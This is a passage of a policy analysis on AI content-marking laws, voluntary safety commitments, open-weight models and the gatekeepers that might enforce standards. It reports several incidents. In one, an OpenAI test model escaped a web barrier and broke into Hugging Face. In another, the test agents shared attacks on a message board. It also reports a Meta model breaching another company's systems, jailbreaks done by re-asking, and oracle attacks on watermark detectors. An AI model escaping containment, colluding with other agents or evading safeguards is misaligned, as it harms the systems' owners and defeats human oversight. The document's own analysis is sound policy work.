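Article 50's marking duty applies to finished systems, not to models alone. A file of weights can't generate anything until someone adds software that takes a prompt, runs the model and returns an image or text. If a company offers the model and the software together, as a website or a desktop program, it provides a system and has to make sure the output carries a mark.

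The AI Act's marking requirement covers open-source systems, because the Act's exemption for them doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or Article 50. A free image generator therefore has to mark its output, as a paid one does.

A start-up that builds an app on an unmarked model doesn't have to develop its own mark. Bontcheva and colleagues allow it to use another company's marking tool, or a watermark that the model's developer has already built in, but it remains responsible if the mark doesn't work. A developer that publishes only models can also sign the code voluntarily to show that its marking meets the requirements. That would make the model more attractive to start-ups, which gives developers a commercial reason to do what the code encourages but doesn't require.

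Some releases are hard to classify because developers often publish weights together with a short program for running them. The code leaves questions about definitions and exceptions to separate guidelines from the European Commission.

### Three kinds of user

When people can run a model at home, marking fails for only some of them.

Ordinary users make pictures for fun, school or a small business, and most have no particular wish to hide that they used AI, so the default setting matters most for them. People rarely change defaults, as the makers of Firefox found with its optional HTTPS mode. Many home-made images will carry a watermark if the usual software for running a model adds one by default, but few will if users have to switch it on. Users can also lose a watermark by accident when they download a version of the model that somebody else has fine-tuned.

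Companies that build products on open models can mark their output as easily as OpenAI can, because their customers send prompts to an app and have no access to the program that generates the image. Most companies in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit that relied on somebody else's model left their output unmarked, because they lacked a sufficient reason to mark it rather than because the weights were open. EU law now gives them a reason, and the authorities there can at least find and fine a business with customers.

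Open weights make voluntary marking close to useless only against people determined to deceive. They can choose an unmarked model, and no default, contract or notice in the documentation will stop them. Marks on hosted services don't always stop them either, since rewording a text or taking a screenshot can be enough to remove the mark. An open model saves them that step and lets them avoid the hosted service's other checks, such as prompt filters.

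The next table uses invented numbers to show how a change of default might affect 1,000 images made with open models. It assumes companies add their own marks under either default and a few deceivers are careless.

| Who made the images | Images | Marked if users must switch marking on | Marked if marking is on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 600 | 60 | 360 |
| Companies' products | 350 | 280 | 280 |
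| Determined deceivers | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 645 |

Coverage of all images nearly doubles, from 34% to about 65%, while coverage of deceptive ones rises only from zero to 10%. The new default would greatly help a researcher who wants to keep AI images out of a dataset, but it would be of very little use to a newsroom checking a suspicious photograph, because that image is probably one of the deceptive ones.

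### How much synthetic content comes from open models?

The table's invented numbers need replacing with real ones, especially the share of circulating AI content that comes from open models, but there is little evidence on this. Casper and colleagues give no overall figure and explain that open-model use is hard to track because no central service handles the requests. Downloads are easier to count, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had more than 3 million a month on Hugging Face when they wrote. But one download may produce no texts or a million, so download counts don't show how much of what people read comes from the model.

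The evidence is stronger for synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and other research, that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. This is expected, since hosted services can refuse such requests. So even if somebody measured open models' share of all AI images, that figure could badly understate their share of the most harmful ones.

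Marking would do little about AI-generated child sexual abuse images. The material is abusive whether or not it carries a label, and the people who make it have strong reasons to avoid traceable tools. A surviving mark might help investigators tell whether an image shows a real child who needs rescuing, but preventing such images depends on what the model can generate.

For political fakes, fraud and fake reviews, the share made with open models matters more to the case for marking, but Casper and colleagues offer no comparable finding. Watermarks in the models' weights could help fill this gap. Xue and colleagues put a different OpenMark watermark into each of three models. Each detector recognised 91–92% of its own model's texts and wrongly flagged at most 1.3% of the texts from either of the others. If popular open models carried such marks, researchers could at least estimate how much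 published text came from versions that nobody had heavily modified.

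## Whether safety standards for the models themselves can tolerate holdouts

Standards for the models themselves are meant to prevent some things from being made at all, which a mark on an image cannot do. Developers are expected to test their models, add safeguards, publish safety frameworks and protect model weights from theft.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove most safeguards from their copies, and protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose. Testing still matters if it happens before release, because a developer that finds something alarming can then decide not to publish.

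### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses and whether it limits which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point for each practice it had publicly documented by the end of 2024. The researchers gave no half points and ignored leaks and press reports.

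The average score was 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The top six companies, all with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Companies did worst on protecting their weights, averaging 17% across the three questions on this commitment. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged a little over 50%.

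These scores measure what companies disclose at least as much as what they do. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some promises also made little sense for the companies that signed them, such as a promise to protect model weights from a company that hardly develops models. But a company could also earn a point by describing a practice that doesn't work. The scores also don't show whether companies changed anything because of their promises.

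Even so, the study is a useful baseline for voluntary safety standards. All 16 companies had signed, but outsiders could find evidence for only about half of what they had promised. DMARC has a similar gap between the domains that publish a record and those that enforce it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as keeping them, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months.

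### What six companies agreed to in 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways
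- An internal team that makes sure these controls work
- An external auditor that checks them independently
- An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord and sent it to other executives, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The accord contained no penalties or dates. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

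The dates followed in December. By the 31st, each of the six companies is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene its board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

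Auditors could supply some of the verification that was missing in 2023, but they will report to the company's own board, so the public may learn little more than before. High compliance might also not mean much, since *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of the practices. Existing controls had not always worked, either. In August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got past a barrier meant to keep it off the web and then broken into Hugging Face's systems.

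The accord also has six signatories, compared with 16 for the 2023 commitments, and no Chinese developer has signed it. None of its four layers limits which weights a company may publish. In August, Meta, whose chief executive drafted the accord, was planning to release the weights of a model called Muse Spark 1.2.

### When one open release is enough

Suppose twelve developers have models that could help someone carry out a serious attack. Eleven follow a voluntary standard, testing their models thoroughly and adding strong safeguards, and the twelfth publishes its weights. The standard covers 92% of the developers, but an attacker who can't get help from the eleven safeguarded models can download the twelfth, so the standard may not have stopped any attack. This is the weakest-link argument against voluntary safety standards.

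The safeguards on recent open models have done little to weaken it. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, but testers got round this by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In a later British and American test, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

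*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example from biology. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, and the model answered.

The weakest-link argument assumes that an unguarded model is the only thing a would-be attacker lacks, which is doubtful for biological weapons. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the model's answer may be wrong.

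It is closer to true for hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself. But even there, open models have had limits. One AISI test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested at the time, typically stalled at around step 11, even though the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders.

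The number of people who try also matters. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a catastrophe, and each would have an average chance of one in 1,000 of succeeding with an unguarded model. If every popular AI service helped them, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. Suppose instead that those services all refuse, and only 100 of the 1,000 bother to set up an open model. If these 100 are typical, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 10%. If they are the most skilled, with a one-in-200 chance each, it falls only to 39%.

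Safeguards adopted by most companies can reduce the danger even when a single successful misuse would be a disaster. They can't eliminate it while people can use an open-weight model instead, and they are least effective against skilled and patient people.

The same reluctance to take trouble helps much more with everyday harms. If nine out of ten people who would have used a chatbot to write scam messages give up when it refuses, there may be far fewer scams, and no single remaining scam undoes the benefit. Harassment and petty hacking probably work similarly. A standard can be useful for these total-effort problems even with many holdouts.

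The strength of this reply depends on how hard open models are to use, which could change quickly. Cost is a small obstacle. AISI estimates that one long run of its network attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The remaining obstacle is mostly the work of setting up the model and removing its safeguards, and one person could do this work for everyone else by offering an unguarded model through a simple website.

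### What a few months' lead is worth

The main reply to the weakest-link argument is that open models trail the best closed ones. If the leading companies follow safety standards, the most dangerous capabilities first appear behind safeguards, and others have time to prepare before open models gain the same capabilities.

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those requiring an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On the long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

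The seven-month figure is for attacks a model carries out on its own, and AISI considers it the weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also didn't try very hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The leading closed models improved sharply in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. If a lag of four to seven months applied to these models, open models would have matched them between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the later British and American test but was still far behind the leading US models on offensive hacking,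 so open models may have taken longer to match the April results.

What could defenders do in such an interval? Imagine a company that makes record-keeping software for hospitals. It gets access to a new closed model on the day it comes out, uses it to search its own code for flaws, and has a corrected version ready after three months. In every month after that, half of the hospitals still running the old version install the new one. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the length of the interval matters:

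| Time until an open model catches up | Hospitals still running the old version |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 7 months | 6% |
| 10 months | under 1% |

Nearly every hospital is ready if the lead is ten months, but if it is four, half of them still have the flaws when anybody can download a model that can find them. Shortening the lag from "six to ten" months to "four to seven" can therefore make a large difference to defenders whose preparations take about that long.

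Governments can speed up the preparations. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 tells federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and to give state and local authorities more access to AI tools for defence (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Giving defenders a new model a month before its public release would also help. In the hospital example, one extra month halves the share of hospitals still exposed.

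Open models lag because the leading companies have better models and don't publish them, not because of safety standards. But the standards can help defenders use the lag to prepare. If the leading closed models helped every attacker who asked, defenders would have no time to prepare, however far behind the open models were. They would also lose that time if someone stole and published a leading company's weights. That makes the low scores for weight security in the study of the 2023 commitments more worrying than low scores for, say, public education, although the leading closed developers were among the few companies that scored anything.

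The benefit is also temporary, and it depends on preparations that can be finished within a few months, as they often can at software companies. Preparing for a new disease could take years, so a lead of seven months would be far too short. AISI tested only hacking and says its estimate can't be applied to other dangers. While hospitals are still installing one fix, the closed companies may also release another model that finds new flaws, which would create a new deadline for fixing them.

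For hacking, safety standards can tolerate holdouts as long as the holdouts' models are some way behind the best ones. A standard that covered only the five or six best developers could provide most of the protection, while one that covered 95% of developers could fail completely if it missed the leader.

### Defenders use open models too

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had run code through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

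Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers. The work required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had found most capable at hacking. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face finished in hours what would usually take days, and it didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company.

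A standard that discouraged open releases would therefore take a tool away from some defenders. Hugging Face is not a neutral source, since its business depends on open models, but its conclusion was limited. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

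Hosted services can also fix part of the problem. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI afterwards let Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved security teams access to models with weaker filters. That helps organisations that providers know and trust, if they apply before an emergency. A small hospital that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply, and may not be allowed to send patients' data to a hosted service.

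When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know that the intruder had used an OpenAI model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays a talk by OpenAI researchers, who traced the incident to agents in a test of an unreleased model. The agents had struggled with their security tasks and began leaving each other notes, which grew into a message board where they shared partly finished attacks. A closed model from a company with a safety framework did the damage, and a holdout's open model helped to clear it up. One incident doesn't show whether this pattern is more common than the reverse, but full adoption of a standard wouldn't have prevented this incident unless the standard's controls had worked.

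### When a rival's release lowers the bar

Holdouts can also affect what adopters do. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the rules wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause.

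These clauses depend on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it decided to publish gpt-oss.

There is a sensible case for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that will explain how to exploit a flaw, a hosted service gives little protection by refusing to explain it, and may turn away people who want to fix the flaw. A company that kept strict rules whatever its rivals did could lose customers to them, leaving more people using less careful products. Some companies might also refuse to sign a standard without such a clause.

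But small additions can compound. Suppose every developer promises that a new release will add no more than 10% to the danger from the models already available. If eight developers use the full allowance, one after another, the total danger more than doubles (1.1 to the power of 8 is 2.14) without any of them breaking its promise. A fixed baseline, such as the models available on a particular date, would prevent this, but it would become stricter as those models fell behind newer ones.

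It is also hard to tell when a rival's model is equally dangerous. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, but on the long simulated attack it matched only the older Opus 4.5. A company that wanted to relax its rules could cite the first result. Equal test scores would not mean equal danger, because far more people can easily use a popular hosted chatbot than can install an open model and strip out its safeguards. Removing the chatbot's safeguards could therefore add a great deal of everyday misuse.

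The lag limits how much open-weight holdouts can weaken the leaders' safeguards. If the best open models are several months behind, they give the leaders a reason to relax safeguards on capabilities that older closed models already had, but not on capabilities that are new in the latest models. A careful clause would make that distinction. Another closed developer at the frontier is probably a greater threat to the leaders' commitment to safeguards, because its model could be as capable as theirs at release.

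### The US review that seems to leave open models out

The June executive order also created a voluntary review of leading models before release. Officials use secret tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it.

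On 4 August the White House showed the details to a group of large AI companies, but it has not shown them to the public. People who were briefed told reporters that a model is covered only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Nobody seems to have defined "state-of-the-art". The document also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

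This may not be the final position. A day later, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the review to open models. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered among the questions outsiders couldn't answer.

Developers of open models disagree about whether being left out helps them. Nolan reports that some expect it to help companies trying to catch up, because they will face fewer obstacles. Others fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

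MacCarthy makes the fullest case for including open models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into another company's systems during a safety test. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense that publishing the weights would excuse 1.2 from a review that 1.1 would have faced.

Reviewing an open model before release is useful even though users can remove its safeguards within minutes. A reviewer can test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with its own fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, and find out what it could do in the worst case. Such a test is most valuable in the weeks before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. MacCarthy answers the objection that reviewing these safeguards is pointless by arguing that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too, for example by fine-tuning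 them. This is true but less persuasive, because the provider of a closed model can still act against misuse after release.

Another objection is that a ban on a dangerous open model would be unenforceable, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and replies that bans still reduce harm by making the forbidden thing harder to get. Governments could pressure the sites and cloud companies through which most people obtain models. The comparison works better for common crimes than for catastrophic ones. A ban that kept a model away from 99% of criminals would greatly reduce fraud, but the remaining 1% might include someone planning a catastrophic crime.

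A voluntary review that included open models would also miss many of the developers that worry Washington most. Meta might submit a model to stay on good terms with the US government, but Moonshot and Alibaba have much less reason to. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". MacCarthy would go outside voluntary standards by requiring any model, open or closed, to pass a review before it can be sold in the US, and by seeking an agreement with China.

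Governments can at least test foreign open models without anyone's permission, because they can download them. AISI did this with GLM-5.2, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also notes that open weights can make a model easier to evaluate. A test after release comes too late to keep the model from attackers, but a hospital's software supplier can learn from a quick one whether it still has four months to fix its code or no time at all.

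## Which companies could penalise holdouts, and whether they would

A government that tests a foreign open model learns what the model can do, but the test gives the developer no reason to follow a standard. Someone has to penalise developers that hold out. Premise 3 of the hopeful argument is that AI content and models pass through gatekeepers much like browser makers and mailbox providers, and that these gatekeepers have a reason to pressure holdouts.

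### What browsers and mailbox providers had going for them

Chrome and Gmail could push a standard because several things were true of both:

- Much of the traffic passed through them, so a website or a newsletter couldn't easily avoid them.
- Software could check compliance automatically.
- Honest actors could comply cheaply, especially once Let's Encrypt offered free certificates.
- Few honest actors suffered. Chrome labelled every unencrypted page only after most page loads were encrypted, and Gmail saved its strictest rules for bulk senders.
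- The gatekeeper gained something. People prefer a safer browser, and Gmail can filter spam better if it knows who sent a message.

A company that fails several of these conditions probably won't penalise anyone unless a law requires it to. Meeting all of them doesn't guarantee a good result, since the mailbox providers did and still asked only for p=none.

### Social media platforms

People would post most faked photographs on social media to reach an audience. Platforms can also check C2PA records automatically, though Indicator's audits showed that some do this far better than others.

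Watermarks are harder to check because each company has its own detector. That may change, because signatories of the EU code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to IPTC. They can use a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector, or put a public signpost in the file identifying the detector a platform should use.

Easier checking also helps people who want to evade detection. Someone with access to a detector can change an image slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues call these "oracle attacks", and recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks before a company opens its detector to the public.

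The larger problem is that platforms put "AI-generated" labels on images from companies that have adopted marking, whereas Chrome put its warning on websites that had not adopted HTTPS. An unmarked AI image looks like any other post. If viewers think less of labelled images, the platform is penalising adopters and rewarding holdouts, so *p* in the model of outside pressure becomes negative. To penalise holdouts, the platform would have to act against unmarked images, which still include nearly all genuine photographs.

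Platforms also have commercial reasons to hesitate. In the two large experiments on political posts, AI labels made people less willing to share the posts, though the study of 1,601 Americans found no such effect. If AI images got 30% of a platform's views and a label reduced sharing of them by 10%, total sharing would fall by 3%, which is a lot for a company that sells advertising. Google and Meta also run image generators, so a label that puts people off AI images could hurt that business too.

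Some platforms may see it differently. People use LinkedIn to find jobs and Pinterest to find things to buy or make, so fakes may annoy them more than they annoy people scrolling for entertainment. This might explain why those two did best in the audit, but it is a guess.

The EU code adds little pressure because it only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the code relies on marks surviving until they reach the viewer but provides "limited comfort" on how this will work across many platforms.

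### Search engines, browsers and cameras

A search engine could rank signed photographs slightly higher, as Google once did with HTTPS sites. This would reward credentials without removing unsigned images from the results. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) lists early uses of the C2PA format in search engines, advertising systems, cameras and phone chips, so the technical groundwork exists.

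Browsers are badly placed to penalise holdouts, even though they display almost everything people see on the web. Very few published images have a C2PA record, so a browser that warned users about images without one would flag nearly every picture.

Camera and phone makers can make signing easy for honest photographers, but they can't penalise a holdout. If a phone signs each photograph automatically, its owner doesn't have to know what C2PA is, just as many bloggers never knew that their hosting company had encrypted their sites. No company can sensibly penalise unsigned photographs until phone makers have introduced automatic signing on a large scale.

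### China makes platforms look for unmarked AI content

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese law has given platforms a job that few of them would have chosen. The rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require AI services to put a hidden label in each file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one on the content. Platforms then have to check each upload:

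| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden AI label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In each case, the platform also adds its own name and a reference number to the metadata. App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents.

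China's rules also apply to home users. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. In the EU, a hobbyist who runs an open model at home has no such duty. A Chinese hobbyist can still leave the label off, but the platform is supposed to look for other evidence that the content is AI-generated.

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, the video app Douyin, the social network Xiaohongshu and others had responded with measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes a mandatory national standard for embedding the metadata in different file formats. A common format should prevent problems like LinkedIn's failure with Meta's images, but this evidence doesn't show how often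 the platforms' labels are right.

Chinese platforms don't apply default deny, because they put no warning on an unmarked photograph without suspicious traces. The system therefore depends on a detector to find those traces. Suppose users upload a million images, of which 20,000 are unmarked AI images and the rest are authentic photographs. A detector that finds 80% of the AI images and wrongly flags 1% of the authentic photographs would flag 16,000 AI images and 9,800 photographs, so about 38% of the warnings would be false.

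The rules also allow a service to provide AI content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep records of this for at least six months. The exception doesn't mention the hidden label.

### What California requires, and from when

California's legislators plan to label all generative AI content "fake" and a significant portion of real content "real", and to make platforms display these labels prominently, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). They aim to raise both *c* and *h* in the formula for unmarked images.

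The plan relies on the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, which legislators have amended several times. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) sets out the platform duties described below, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets out those for model hosts and cameras. CalMatters reproduces SB 1000, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect.

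| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI image, video and audio generators with over a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in the output and offer a free tool for checking it |
| 30 September 2026 | All such generators available to the public in California | The same, with some changes |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect and display records of origin, and don't knowingly remove them |
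| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host model downloads | Don't knowingly offer generators that fail to mark their output |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Add a record of origin by default, as far as is feasible |

Violations cost $5,000 each. For generators, large platforms and device makers, every day counts as a separate violation.

California's platform duty addresses much of what went wrong in the audits. From January, a large platform will break the law if it knowingly removes a C2PA record that it could feasibly have kept. But platforms don't have to do anything about marks that aren't compatible with widely adopted standards, so they may be free to ignore a company's own watermark. They also have no duty to act on unmarked images, so the law doesn't make them penalise holdouts.

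Ordinary editing, such as cropping, can still break the link between an image and its C2PA record. WITNESS (2026) described this as one of the most common ways records get lost on major platforms, in a letter to Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author. It asked legislators to require AI companies' editing tools to write a new record pointing back to the old one, but the enacted text does not require this.

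SB 1000 also ended the duty to offer users a visible label. Becker worried that such labels make unlabelled content look authentic, as the fact-checking experiments found. But from January, platforms will have to tell viewers when a record identifies an image as AI-generated, and many viewers may therefore assume that unlabelled images there are authentic.

Signed photographs will spread slowest because the duty applies only to new devices. If all new devices sign from 2028 and people replace a random quarter of all cameras and phones each year, the share that sign photographs will be 25% after one year, 58% after three and 90% after eight. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no one switches signing off and that platforms keep every record. If AI companies mark 90% of their images, a missing mark would not start to count as evidence that an image is AI-generated until about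 2036.

### The case against default deny

Even if most honest photographs carried signatures, treating the rest as suspect would raise serious objections. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner may have the only evidence, and may be in danger if identified. C2PA records can include the exact location and details about the creator. Kaye and Dixon note that the coalition's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

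The format has some privacy protections. Under its specifications, people can remove sensitive details, and products should make its use optional. California's platforms have to display only information that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user, such as the type of device. A newsroom or human rights group can also check the video and sign a copy in its own name without naming the source, but that doesn't help a witness who has no such contacts. Kaye and Dixon warn that companies may not implement the privacy protections as intended. People also have little choice about signing if platforms make unsigned content hard to find.

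People with older devices face a similar penalty. Many can't afford a new phone, and a free photo-signing app would help them only partly, because a trustworthy camera signature requires secure hardware. Free signing tools therefore can't do for photography everything that Let's Encrypt did for websites, where software can quickly check who controls a domain.

Platforms could partly remedy this by showing viewers the security level of each signing certificate, which version 2.3 of the C2PA standard defines. Someone with an old phone and a free app would then have a weak credential instead of none. Small software developers would benefit too, if they could get a basic certificate without paying for the assessment that a large camera maker can afford.

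Young and colleagues also worry about false accusations, and recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and clearly separate weaker evidence. A platform could also write "origin unknown" instead of "suspected AI", which is fairer to an honest photographer whose record got lost in a messaging app. But if the label appears on half of all pictures, viewers will learn to ignore it.

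The hardest objection to answer is that power would be concentrated. Some body would decide which certificates count, and a few platforms would decide how harshly to treat content without an accepted one. A government that disliked a group of journalists could put pressure on either. C2PA's public register of approved products makes some of these decisions visible, but it includes no way for a photographer who loses most of their audience to appeal. Browser makers have comparable power over websites, but an honest site can usually regain their approval by getting a free certificate.

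The best approach is to start small, as Chrome did with pages that asked for passwords. A platform could begin with news agencies that volunteer for strict treatment, and refuse unsigned photographs posted under their names. Like a p=reject policy for email, this would stop some impersonation. It wouldn't affect anonymous witnesses, because they post under other names, but it also wouldn't help against fakes posted without a named source.

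### Sites that host model downloads

Most people who use open models get them from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, so these sites seem well placed to control access to the models. From 1 January 2027, California will bar such sites from knowingly offering a generative AI system that fails to mark its images, video or audio as the law requires.

*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August analysis by a software developer, explains why removing the million-user threshold matters for model hosts. Under the old threshold, hosts would have had to consider perhaps a dozen large companies, but the duty now seems to cover any hobbyist's modified image generator that someone in California can download. The law also sets no minimum size for hosts, so it could apply to a university's download page. The developer expects cautious hosts to filter uploads, block Californians, or demand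 a declaration from everyone who publishes a model.

It isn't clear what a host would have to check, or whether the FLUX.2 download, whose watermark is optional, counts as marking its output. The law requires marks that are extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only as far as technically feasible, and no such mark exists for a model that people can retrain at home. The developer concludes that either the feasibility clause excuses open models altogether or publishing them in California is illegal, and that the text doesn't make clear which. Courts may well avoid reading the law as a ban, but a host's lawyers have to plan for that possibility.

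The word "knowingly" also gives hosts a reason to wait for complaints rather than test every image generator and learn which ones break the rules. The penalty may be small, too. The clause that counts each day as a separate violation doesn't name model hosts, so a host that leaves an offending model up for a year might owe $5,000 instead of $1.8 million.

Hosts could instead act on their own initiative, but they have little to gain. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models freely. Hugging Face and GitHub, together with Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, campaigned against another part of SB 1000, which would have made developers revoke the licence of anyone who removed the marking. They argued that open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable, and that a notice in the documentation should be enough, as it is under the EU code.

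Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misrepresented how free software licences work, and that the AI systems in question weren't free software anyway. WITNESS agreed and wanted to keep revocation. It feared that people would stop relying on marks if some AI content carried them and similar content from careless licensees didn't.

Under the legislators' compromise, a developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't comply, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General. This could work well against an identifiable company. But developers don't have to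 monitor anyone, so they will rarely find out when someone who downloaded a model anonymously disables the marking.

Model-safety standards would be even harder for a host to enforce, because it could ask each developer for a safety report but couldn't easily tell whether the testing was any good. Developers might then upload a page of reassuring text, much as domain owners adopted the email standard DMARC with the setting p=none, which doesn't ask receivers to block mail that fails the check.

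### Clouds, app stores, payment companies and insurers

Cloud providers have leverage over the largest open models because these need several expensive chips and won't run on a gaming PC. A provider can decline to offer a model in its own catalogue. But customers can also rent an empty machine and load whatever they like, and the provider would have to inspect the machine to find out what they are running. A hospital that chose this arrangement to protect patients' data would object to that. The provider also earns money from every hour the machine runs, so it would lose revenue by turning these customers away.

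Apple and Google review the apps in their stores, so they could test whether an image app marks its pictures. Apple apparently didn't require marking in early 2025, since few of the apps in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit did it. If Apple rejected an app, its maker could still offer the same service on a website.

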